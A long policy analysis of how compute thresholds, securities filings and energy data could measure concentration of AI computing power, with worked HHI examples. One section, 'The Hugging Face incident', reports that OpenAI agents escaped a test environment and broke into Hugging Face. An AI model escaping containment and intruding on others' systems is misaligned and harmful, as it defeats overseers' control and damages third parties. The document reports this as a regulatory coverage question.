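The figures in securities filings are mostly in dollars, which convert badly into computing power. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for an H100, $1 billion pays for about 57,000 chips for a year. At $4 an hour it pays for half as many. Electrical power is a better starting point, because a chip's power needs vary less than its price. The number of chips at a site is roughly

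N ≈ P ÷ p

Here P is the site's power and p the power per chip, including a share of the servers, network and cooling. One of the deals that Cape Fear Advisors found is a 401-megawatt lease with TeraWulf, a data-centre company. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, the site has room for

401,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 286,000 chips.

The figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip fits an efficient site full of H100s, with 1.3 for the server and 0.1 for cooling and other losses. If the 401 megawatts cover only the computing equipment, as such leases often specify, the estimate rises to about 308,000 chips. If the site uses Nvidia's newer chips, which need around 2 kilowatts each, the estimate falls to about 200,000. Anthropic also uses chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, which have different power needs. A lease describes the finished site, so far fewer chips may be running today.

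The uncertainty grows when an analyst converts chips into computing power. A newer Nvidia chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so the lowest chip count, 200,000, gives the highest computing power, equal to about 500,000 H100s. Even if the power figure is exact, the same lease could therefore represent anything from 286,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents.

As a rough check, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 would power about 1.36 million chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, while Epoch AI estimated that it had 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figure is 25 per cent higher, and a difference in that direction is expected if OpenAI had some newer chips.

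Shares of computing power estimated from electrical power can also be wrong. Suppose two firms have 100 megawatts each, one with H100s and the other with newer chips. The second would have almost two thirds of their combined computing power, despite having only half the electrical power. An energy report that included the type of chip would remove most of this error.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the International Trade Administration's guide for American exporters. The Act's strictest safety duties apply to "high-performance" AI. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as at least 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute, the same number as in California and New York. The word "cumulative" suggests that training after the first run also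 counts.

Companies above the threshold must manage risks throughout the system's life and report what they have done to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* reports that the draft safety notice combined the compute threshold with other criteria, so a large training run alone might not make a company subject to the duty. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that an early draft of the decree also mentioned a possible grace period.

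The ministry could at least count the companies that file, and the Act can apply to foreign developers whose systems affect the Korean market. But the reports cover safety measures, and the Act does not require the ministry to publish them or list the companies. The Korean duty adds little to the American state laws as a way to measure concentration.

China has a public register of generative AI services that uses no compute threshold. Since August 2023, companies whose services are able to influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. They describe their training data and safety tests in their applications, but the regulator publishes only each service's name, company, province and registration date.

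By the end of 2024 the register contained 302 services. Most are far from the frontier, and some companies have several, so treating each as an equal competitor would give an HHI of 33 and misleadingly suggest an extremely fragmented market. The measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public. The register can help identify Chinese developers that American and European filings miss, but data on their size would have to come from other sources.

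### Which figures are already public

The public can get figures for named firms only from the securities filings. China's register names firms but has no figures for computing power. The EU database records the electrical power of each building, but outsiders can see only national and European totals.

| Source | Trigger | Recipient | What the public can see | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy database | 500 kilowatts of installed IT power | Commission and member states | Totals and averages by country and for the EU | In force |
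| EIA survey | Selection by the agency | EIA | No company or national totals | Voluntary pilot; compulsory survey planned |
| Cloud-customer rule | Foreign customer's large training run | Commerce Department | Nothing | Proposed in 2024, not final when the 2023 order ended |
| AI diffusion rule | Export of advanced chips or model weights | Commerce Department | Nothing | Abandoned in May 2025 |
| Chip export licences | Export to a restricted destination | Commerce Department | Statistics such as totals by country | In force |
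| US securities filings | Public offering or listing of shares | SEC | Spending, leases, major suppliers and control, by company | In force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations, with other criteria | Ministry of Science and ICT | No required list or figures | In force |
| China's register | Public service able to influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration | Names of services and companies | In force |

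Securities filings are also the least direct measure of computing power, because a reader must guess the price, type and delivery date of the chips. The energy reports don't require a guess about price, and they cover private companies as well as listed ones. If the EU published each site's owner and installed power, outsiders could calculate how concentrated ownership of European data centres is, though they would still need to find out who rents them.

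## Compute thresholds and the models they miss

In the EU, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois, whether a developer must file depends mainly on how much computing it used to train a model, so the compute threshold largely determines which firms appear in the data. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Those models fall below the threshold in all three American states.

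### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Lawmakers wanted to identify potentially dangerous models before their release. A model can't be tested before it exists, but its developer can estimate its training compute in advance. In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued that training compute was the best trigger then available because it tended to rise with a model's capabilities and risks, and outsiders could in principle verify it. Training compute was also so expensive that a high threshold would spare small firms.

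Heim and Koessler recommended using a compute threshold only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the regulator, and tests of the model would then help determine which safety measures it needed. They also expected regulators to update the threshold and add other measures as the technology changed.

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to an essay Epoch AI co-wrote with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. More pre-training meant a larger model and more data, which consistently produced a more capable model. Training compute alone could therefore rank models by capability fairly well.

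### What Anthropic disclosed

The disclosure came in an article about how AI companies could jointly slow their progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026).

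Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports the statement on compute and Kaplan's explanation that algorithms have improved quickly. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same point on X and added that people often overestimate how much compute goes into Anthropic's models.

McCandlish's statement allows for exceptions because it covers only "most" of the Claude models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The commenter, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations and that several of the smaller Opus models used less.

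The statement also leaves out unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's article, lists three of them. The newest, from November, scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capabilities index, while Fable 5.2, the best model the company had released, scored 179.4.

According to backslashN, McCandlish confirmed on X that the total includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. California's law counts such training too, so Anthropic could not have got below the threshold simply by leaving it out. It is less clear whether Anthropic counted the computing used to produce private synthetic data, as the EU requires. If it did not, the same model could be below 10^26 operations by Anthropic's count and above it by the European Commission's.

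No regulator has published anything that would let outsiders check Anthropic's claim that most Claude models in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Anthropic has a commercial reason to look efficient, but it also used the disclosure to argue for stricter rules that would cover more of its own models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on McCandlish's post, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information had a competitive downside.

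The news led Nesov to revise an estimate in a way that shows how outsiders can go wrong. Nesov had guessed that the original training of the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations, using 8-bit numbers on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. The new guess is 16-bit numbers and about 25,000 H100s. Half as many chips, each performing half as many operations per second, gives

3 × 10^26 × ½ × ½ = 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

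The estimate fell by a factor of four, from three times the threshold to 25% below it. Correcting an assumption about numerical precision accounted for a factor of two of that drop. Anyone who uses outside estimates to predict which models must be reported could make the same mistake.

### When a missed model means a missed firm

The state laws apply to a developer once it has trained one model using more than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic has trained such a model, it counts as a frontier developer, though it does not have to publish transparency reports for its smaller models. New York and Illinois will list developers rather than models, so their lists should be more complete than a list of models would be.

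This protection may weaken. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer could in future keep every training run at or below 10^26 operations and stay at the frontier without slowing its research. A new company that did this would never appear on either state's list, while older companies that had crossed the threshold once would still meet the definition of a frontier developer. The lists could therefore omit the most efficient new competitors and make the industry look more concentrated than it is.

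### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the threshold of 10^26 operations.

The public evidence does not establish that training compute was the reason SB 53 did not cover the break-in. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the break-in did not meet the law's "reporting threshold", which could mean the model's training compute or the seriousness of the incident. A break-in that injured nobody might not qualify as a critical safety incident even if training the model took 10^27 operations. McCandlish also said that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures, so the information about OpenAI's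 model must have come from elsewhere.

A lower compute threshold would cover more models but would not change which incidents count. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that would address both problems, including broader incident reporting and state baseline standards for all AI companies.

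### How a model can outperform its compute figure

The simplest reason is better algorithms. Barnett (2025), of MIRI, warned that algorithmic progress could make it less effective to govern AI through computing power, because developers would need less of it for the same result. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that takes C operations today will take

C ÷ g^t

operations after t years. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Suppose this happened every year. A developer that needs 3 × 10^26 operations now could match the same model with 10^26 next year, and with about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. It would take just over three years to fall from well above the American threshold to below the EU's.

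This calculation holds the model's ability constant. The leading firms can use the same improvements to build more capable models, and Epoch AI expects the developers that spend the most on computing to keep producing the most capable ones. Anthropic's disclosure weakens that expectation for single training runs, but not necessarily for whole firms. Kaplan still says computing is perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

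Developers can also get more from each operation by using it after pre-training. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning. It scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48 per cent. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, the score rose from 50 to 95 per cent. Part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer before it answered. Epoch AI believes the extra training used less than 10 per cent as much computing as GPT-4o's pre-training, though OpenAI has not published either figure. At that rate, a developer could start with a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, make a similar improvement and keep the total under 10^26.

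R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 10 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71 per cent after 8,000 training steps. Epoch AI estimates that those steps used one fifth as much computing as pre-training.

Kaplan's comparison of two other OpenAI models gives the same impression. GPT-4.5 had a lower pre-training loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), meaning it predicted text better. But o3, which had more reinforcement learning, scored higher on Anthropic's capability index (149 against 137). Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so comparisons between the two companies' models are less reliable than this comparison within OpenAI.

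Reinforcement learning may create less of a gap in coverage as developers do more of it, because the EU and the states count the computing it uses towards their thresholds. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the computing used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training.

Distillation leaves a more lasting gap. A small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", and the student's total excludes the compute used to train the teacher. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. If a teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations, a student trained with 3 per cent of that compute would take 6 × 10^24 and fall below even the EU's threshold. Modern models may not compress as well, but Meta distilled its small and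 medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

A firm that trains both the teacher model and the student model has to report the teacher, so a count of firms remains correct. But a competitor that trains a student on text from someone else's model may end up with a strong model and nothing to report.

The EU counts the computing used to produce synthetic data towards its threshold, but the 2023 American order did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, which used an unusually large share of synthetic data, this computing came to about 25 per cent of the pre-training budget. It is becoming harder to decide which computing falls into this category. The Chinese developer Moonshot used models to create whole practice environments for Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and marking criteria. Developers also use models to filter data and to write out the intermediate steps of mathematics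 problems. Epoch AI argues that current counting rules do not neatly cover this work.

Rules on training compute don't cover what happens after training. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to files, databases and other tools, which makes it a much better programmer without further training. A model can also do better if its owner uses more computing power for each answer. Two firms with identical models may therefore have quite different abilities if one has many more chips, even though their training figures would be the same.

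Legislators could correct for better pre-training algorithms by lowering the threshold from time to time. Epoch AI doubts that this would be enough for the other changes, because nobody knows how much an operation used for distillation or reinforcement learning improves a model compared with one used for pre-training.

### A fixed threshold also captures more models

As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so a run at the EU's threshold takes

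10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds,

or about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $14 million. That is a large sum for a university but not for a well-funded start-up. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at the same price.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90 per cent ranges). They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year. Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025.

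Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to be cautious about both the count and the forecast. Both depend on outside estimates of training compute, and if those were too high for Claude, they may be too high for other models. Such errors matter most for models near a threshold. If outsiders put a model at 3 × 10^26 and the true figure were a quarter of that, the model would fall below the higher threshold but stay above the lower one.

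Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, also identifies a risk that the law will gradually cover more developers than the legislature intended. California's annual review of its definitions is meant to prevent this. The review now also has to consider that a fixed threshold can miss some of the best models, even when it covers many ordinary ones.

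Defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far can keep the number of covered models steady. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering models within a factor of ten of that run and expected it to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. This would suit a study of the frontier better than a fixed threshold. But regulators would have to know the size of the largest run, which developers usually keep secret, and a firm might not know whether it was covered until a competitor had filed. An efficient model could still fall below the threshold.

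### The dispute over 10^25

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that the American laws cover large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 operations. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the company had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a lower threshold would burden smaller developers.

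Sacks's objection has some merit, because a training run at the lower threshold would cost about $14 million instead of $140 million, and many more companies can afford that. But most of the states' duties apply only to companies that also have annual revenue above $500 million. If legislators lowered the compute threshold and kept the revenue test, a small company would still not have to file an ownership statement in New York or hire an auditor in Illinois. In California it might have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, unless the lower threshold applied only to large developers, as Anthropic proposes.

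McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Suppose Anthropic used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model, and a rival used 2 × 10^26 to train an equally capable one. The rival's model is already covered, so the new threshold would add only Anthropic's. The argument is reasonable, but neither Anthropic nor anyone else can confirm it while developers keep their training compute figures secret.

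A threshold of 10^25 would produce better data on concentration than 10^26. It would match the EU's threshold, so analysts could compare the firms in each place. It would also cover large companies just behind the leaders, which could help show whether the leaders had close competitors. It would not work permanently, because the improvements that took frontier models below 10^26 could eventually take some below 10^25.

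### Other triggers

According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, California's annual review must weigh outside verification, whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them, and how simple this is to determine. The main alternatives to training compute do well on some of these criteria and badly on others.

| Trigger | Can a developer tell before training? | Can outsiders check? | Whom it would miss |
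|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of one model | Roughly | Rarely, because developers keep it secret | Developers of efficient or distilled models |
| Annual revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes, for listed companies | Developers that live on investors' money |
| Cost of training one model | Roughly | Rarely | Developers of efficient or distilled models |
| Results of capability tests | No | Yes, for released models | Developers that keep their best models private |
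| Firm's total computing for AI development | Roughly, from its budget | Partly, for listed companies | Firms that can classify the work as something else |

A revenue trigger on its own would cover many companies that train no models, which is why the states combine it with compute. Legislators have also tried a spending trigger. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. As chips become cheaper, a dollar threshold corresponds to more compute. For example, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations at $2 per chip-hour and twice as many at $1. A dollar threshold therefore captures fewer ordinary models over time, but it still misses a leading model that was cheap to train.

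Capability tests address that problem directly, and the European Commission can already use them to designate a model below its threshold. Kaplan thinks they are also harder to manipulate than pre-training loss. As 机器之心 explains, a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for it. To get a lower score on a broad set of tests, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch the lie.

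Test results are much less useful than counts of operations for calculating shares, because scores cannot be added together. A model that scores 180 on Anthropic's index is not twice as capable as one that scores 90, so a firm's score divided by the industry total would mean nothing. Officials could use the tests to decide which firms to include and then ask those firms about their computing power.

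Epoch AI suggests that governments could regulate the organisation instead of the individual model, which would avoid many arguments about what counts as training. A single run is very small compared with the rest of a large developer's computing. Anthropic reported $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A run of 10^26 operations, at $140 million, would be about 1.4 per cent of that. A company of this size could keep every run below the threshold and still be easy to identify from its spending.

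Deciding which computing to include is difficult. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for a different purpose: limiting the computing that companies use to make AI more capable. Although counting everything a company does would be simplest, they prefer to exclude some work, partly so that companies can use the remaining computing for safety research, and partly because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information.

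Their definition is deliberately overinclusive, because companies would have a reason to relabel research as something else. It also excludes activities that need little computing. A reporting duty could use the same approach. The incentive to relabel would be weaker if the figures were used only for statistics. With this approach, an analyst would have one annual total for each firm, including failed experiments and other work that the model-based duties leave out.

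### What a change in the number of filers means

Suppose eight firms are at the frontier, and six of them have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The other two use more efficient methods and have never crossed that threshold. The official list includes only the six, which gives a minimum HHI of 1,667. With all eight firms, the minimum would be 1,250.

The legislature then lowers the threshold to 10^25. The two missing firms join the list, along with six others that train mid-sized models. The list now has 14 firms, and the minimum HHI falls to 714. A reader unaware of the new rule could conclude that competition had increased sharply, although no firm had gained or lost any computing power.

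Better algorithms can produce a misleading change in the other direction. If developers learn to train their next models with a third of the computing power, the European Commission may receive fewer notifications even as more firms reach the frontier. If computing also becomes cheaper, the number of notifications may stay constant while the firms submitting them change. Regulators cannot tell these causes apart from a count of filers alone.

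The Commission collects an estimate of each model's training compute, so it could continue its old data series after lowering its threshold. If it had moved from 10^26 to 10^25, for example, it could still count the models above 10^26. It could not continue the series after raising the threshold, because firms would stop notifying it of new models between the old and new thresholds. New York and Illinois do not collect compute figures, so if either state lowers its threshold, its list will not show which of the newly listed firms are recent entrants and which the old rule had missed.

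## Whether the filings can be added up into market shares

To calculate an HHI from all the filings described so far, including those that American companies would have made under the 2023 order, an official would have to choose a quantity, convert it to a common unit, add up each firm's figures and divide by a total. Any of these steps can go wrong, even if every firm reports honestly. The examples that follow use invented firms and figures, except where they name a real company.

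### Choosing a quantity

A training run is a flow (computing done over a period), and a cluster is a stock (capacity on a given date). A count of models measures neither, because it ignores size.

Suppose firms X and Y each have 100,000 H100s and run them all year at 40 per cent utilisation. Each firm performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. X trains one model with 6 × 10^26 operations, and Y trains three models with 2 × 10^26 each. Both use their remaining capacity to run experiments and serve customers.

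| Quantity | X's share | Y's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of chips | 50% | 50% | 5,000 |
| Total training compute in the year | 50% | 50% | 5,000 |
| Training compute of the largest model | 75% | 25% | 6,250 |
| Number of models | 25% | 75% | 6,250 |

Market shares based on each firm's largest model give the same HHI as shares based on its number of models, but a different firm leads under each measure. An official who published only the HHI would hide this difference.

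The EU's notifications come closest to measuring computing used over a period, but an official can't get a year's total by adding up the notifications that arrive that year. A provider estimates the total computing for a model before the main run begins. If the run starts in November and reinforcement learning continues into the spring, the notification puts all of that computing in the first year.

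Combined models can cause double counting. Developers sometimes make a model by averaging the weights of two others, and the European Commission then counts the computing used to train both towards the new model's total. If a provider trained two models with 2 × 10^25 operations each, averaged them and notified the Commission of all three, the notifications would add up to 8 × 10^25 operations, twice what the provider used.

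Counting chips on a fixed date avoids both problems. It also includes chips a developer uses for unreleased models, which may never appear in a notification. It is therefore the better basis for measuring concentration, but the only AI reporting rule that required anything similar was in the revoked American order.

### Converting chips to a common unit

Firms own different chips, so officials need a way to compare them. In *AI Chip Users* (2026), Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists Amazon's Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion operations per second and the H100 at 1,979 trillion, so a million Trainium2s count as about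 656,000 H100-equivalents.

If a chip can't work with 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead. Read literally, this rule would count a chip with the H100's 16-bit speed but no 8-bit mode as half an H100, even if its owner trained only with 16-bit numbers. Comparing all chips at 16-bit precision would fix this case but undervalue chips that are especially fast with 8-bit numbers.

Even a law that specified one precision would therefore favour some chips over others. Epoch AI cautions that peak speed only approximates a chip's usefulness, which depends on the work it does. If firms reported how many chips of each type they had, officials could calculate shares in several units and check whether the ranking changed. They couldn't do this with a single figure for each cluster's computing power, which is what the Federal Register text of the 2023 order required.

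Training totals have a similar problem in the EU, which counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. If two developers run identical clusters for 60 days at the same utilisation, the one that trains with 8-bit numbers can report twice as many operations. An official also couldn't combine EU totals with figures filed under the American order, because Epoch AI points out that only the EU counts the computing used to generate synthetic data.

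### A fleet split across several sites

A threshold for each cluster can remove the largest firm from the data altogether. Suppose one company has 300,000 H100s, divided equally among four unlinked sites, and a rival has 110,000 at a single site. The 2023 order's threshold was 10^20 operations per second. At 16-bit precision, each of the larger company's sites has a speed of

75,000 × 10^15 = 7.5 × 10^19 operations per second,

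which is below the threshold. The rival's site reaches 1.1 × 10^20 and is above it. Only the rival files, so it appears to have 100 per cent of the computing power, and the HHI is 10,000.

At 8-bit precision, each of the four sites reaches 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second, so both companies file. The choice of precision alone keeps the smaller company from looking like a monopolist. The filings then show the true shares, 73 and 27 per cent, and the HHI is about 6,070.

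The larger company may have built several sites without meaning to hide anything, because no single place had enough electricity or because it wanted to be near its customers. The proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) would have counted the four sites together only if fast links had joined them. To cover unlinked sites, the threshold would have to apply to a company's total capacity. The company in the example has 3 × 10^20 operations per second in total, so it would then have to file at either precision.

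### Firms that do not file

Suppose that five firms, A to E, hold 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of all computing power. The HHI is

40² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 5² = 2,850.

If D and E do not file, the official sees only 85 of every 100 units of computing power. A, B and C then appear to hold 47.1, 35.3 and 17.6 per cent, and the HHI rises to 3,772. D and E may not have to file because they are too small, or because they train efficiently enough to stay below a compute threshold.

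Missing firms can raise or lower the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). If three firms hold 80, 10 and 10 per cent of the market, the HHI is 6,600. If the leader doesn't file, the other two appear to have half the market each, and the HHI falls to 5,000. An official who knows only that some firms are missing can't tell whether the result is too high or too low.

A reliable outside estimate of the total would help a great deal. Suppose the official knows that there are 100 units altogether and that A, B and C have reported everything they hold. These three contribute

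40² + 30² + 15² = 2,725

points to the index. If the other 15 units belong to a huge number of tiny firms, they add almost nothing. If they all belong to one firm, they add 15² = 225. The HHI must therefore be between 2,725 and 2,950, and the official can calculate this range without knowing who the missing firms are.

The method fails if the firms that file leave out some of their own chips. If the missing 15 units are at small, unreported sites that belong to A, the true HHI is

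55² + 30² + 15² = 4,150,

far above the top of the range. For measuring concentration, complete reports from a few large firms are therefore more useful than partial reports from many.

### Owners and users

Now suppose that all five firms file, but C owns no chips and rents its 15 units from A. If the official counts by user, the HHI is still 2,850. If the official counts by owner, A has 55 units and C disappears:

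55² + 30² + 10² + 5² = 4,050.

If A reports the chips it owns and C reports the 15 units of those chips that it uses, an official who adds up the filings counts the 15 units twice and gets a total of 115 instead of 100. The resulting HHI of about 3,230 does not measure the concentration of either ownership or use.

Real figures differ just as much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI puts their combined share at 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. But the five developers in its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) used only about 31 per cent of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Both the 71 and the 31 per cent are five-firm concentration ratios for AI computing power on the same date, but the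 first measures ownership and the second measures use. OpenAI is probably the largest user but is not among the main owners.

Some chips have more than one owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions joint ventures and special-purpose companies that own part of some data centres, including some of xAI's. Microsoft also obtains computing power from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers. If an investment company, a small cloud company, Microsoft and a developer all reported the same chips, adding up the filings would count them four times.

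It can also be unclear which company is using the computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer other companies' models to their own cloud customers. Anthropic pays for the computing that runs its models in this way and records all the revenue as its own, so Epoch AI counts that computing as Anthropic's. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20 per cent of the revenue from comparable Microsoft products and did not pay for the computing, so Epoch AI leaves that computing out of OpenAI's total. Such decisions may change the estimates for these developers by about 10 to 25 per cent. A law that required firms to report how much computing they "use" would have to define who counts as the user, or two developers with similar businesses could report quite different amounts.

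Officials could avoid double counting if each owner reported how much it rented to each large customer. They could then enter each chip once in a table with a row for each owner and a column for each final user. In the example, A's row would have 40 units in A's own column and 15 in C's. The row totals would give the owners' shares, and the column totals would give the users' shares.

Shares by owner and shares by tenant both matter for the political worry about concentration, because the tenant decides which models to train but may depend on the owner to renew the lease.

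### What national filings leave out

A register of American companies would omit foreign owners, but at present this would distort ownership shares only slightly. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, less than any one of the leading American owners. If the register omitted only the Chinese companies, every other company's share would be about a twentieth too high, and those companies' contribution to the HHI would be about 11 per cent too high.

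The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. It doubts that smuggling reaches the millions of chips needed to narrow the gap significantly. Rented capacity would be harder to trace, since a register of owners would list it under the cloud company.

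American companies' foreign sites could be a larger gap in a purely national register. The big cloud companies often build outside the United States, but Epoch AI did not break down its ownership figures by country. Its separate map of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power. An outsider would therefore struggle to estimate how much the register had missed.

Government systems are also mostly outside these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a public authority counts as a provider only if it places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A defence ministry that trained a model for its own use would probably have nothing to notify. The American proposal of 2024 covered companies and other organisations, but its definition of who had to report did not mention government agencies. This gap would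 concern anyone worried about a government using AI to escape democratic control, though it might matter little to a competition authority.

Filings about training also leave out the computing used to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of the company's capacity.

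### Choosing the total

Filings provide the numerator of each market share, but an official still has to choose the denominator. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. In September it published estimates for each developer, with central figures of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. These add up to about 6.1 million.

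The world total depends on whether it includes chips that have been sold but not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. About 16 million of those were operating if installation lagged sales by three months, or about 12 million if the lag was six months.

| Total used | H100-equivalents | Combined share of the five developers | Their contribution to the HHI |
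|---|---|---|---|
| The five developers only | 6.1 million | 100% | 2,220 |
| Chips operating, six-month delay | 12 million | 51% | 580 |
| Chips operating, three-month delay | 16 million | 38% | 325 |
| All chips sold | 20 million | 31% | 210 |

If the total includes only the five developers, the concentration index is well above 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. If any of the world totals is used instead, the five contribute less than a third of that threshold to the index. The complete index would be higher because other users also contribute to it, but Epoch AI does not have figures for each of them.

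If chips take six months to install, Epoch AI's statement that the five developers used less than half of the total is wrong on the September figures. The estimates for individual developers are uncertain too. The 90 per cent range for Google DeepMind is 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, mainly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and other products. Together, the five developers would have 27 per cent of the 16 million if all were at the bottom of their ranges, and 55 per cent if all were at the top. The five estimates are unlikely to all be wrong by so much in the same direction, but filings could narrow this range considerably.

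The choice of total also determines which changes an index can detect. Epoch AI gives a deliberately simple illustration. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled theirs every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. Suppose the two were always equal in size. An index for these two alone would stay at 5,000 throughout. Measured against the world total, their contribution would rise from

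10² + 10² = 200 to 40² + 40² = 3,200.

An official who divided each developer's computing power only by the frontier developers' combined total would miss the change entirely. That total is still useful for showing how evenly the leaders are matched.

Officials can estimate the world total without a filing from every owner. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with chip makers' revenue and estimates of average chip prices, then uses company disclosures and analysts' reports to divide the chips among owners. A significant minority of the chips remains in a category called "Other". The method for missing firms can handle this category as long as none of its chips belong to a firm already counted.

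### The minimum fields

To calculate shares of ownership and use, officials would need the items in the left-hand column of the table below. Each report would have to cover all of a firm's chips, including those abroad and at sites too small to count as large clusters. Officials could use each site's location and unique identifier to match an owner's report with its tenant's. The list leaves out training compute because officials can calculate shares of the stock of chips without it, but it would help them decide which firms belong at the frontier.

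The 2023 order and the rule proposed to carry it out come closest to covering this list. The EU's *Model Documentation Form* covers chips in more detail, but only those used to train a particular model. The largest gap is the link between owners and users, which none of these laws requires firms to report in full. Securities filings show part of this link for listed companies, but mostly in dollars.

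| Field needed | 2023 US order and 2024 proposed rule (neither in force) | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | EU energy database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm and whoever controls it | Firm | Provider | Developer; large owners in New York and Illinois | Data centre's owner and operator |
| Number of chips of each type, at all sites | Total computing power of each cluster above the threshold | Chip-days by type for training a model, on request | No | Electrical power of each site, with no chip types |
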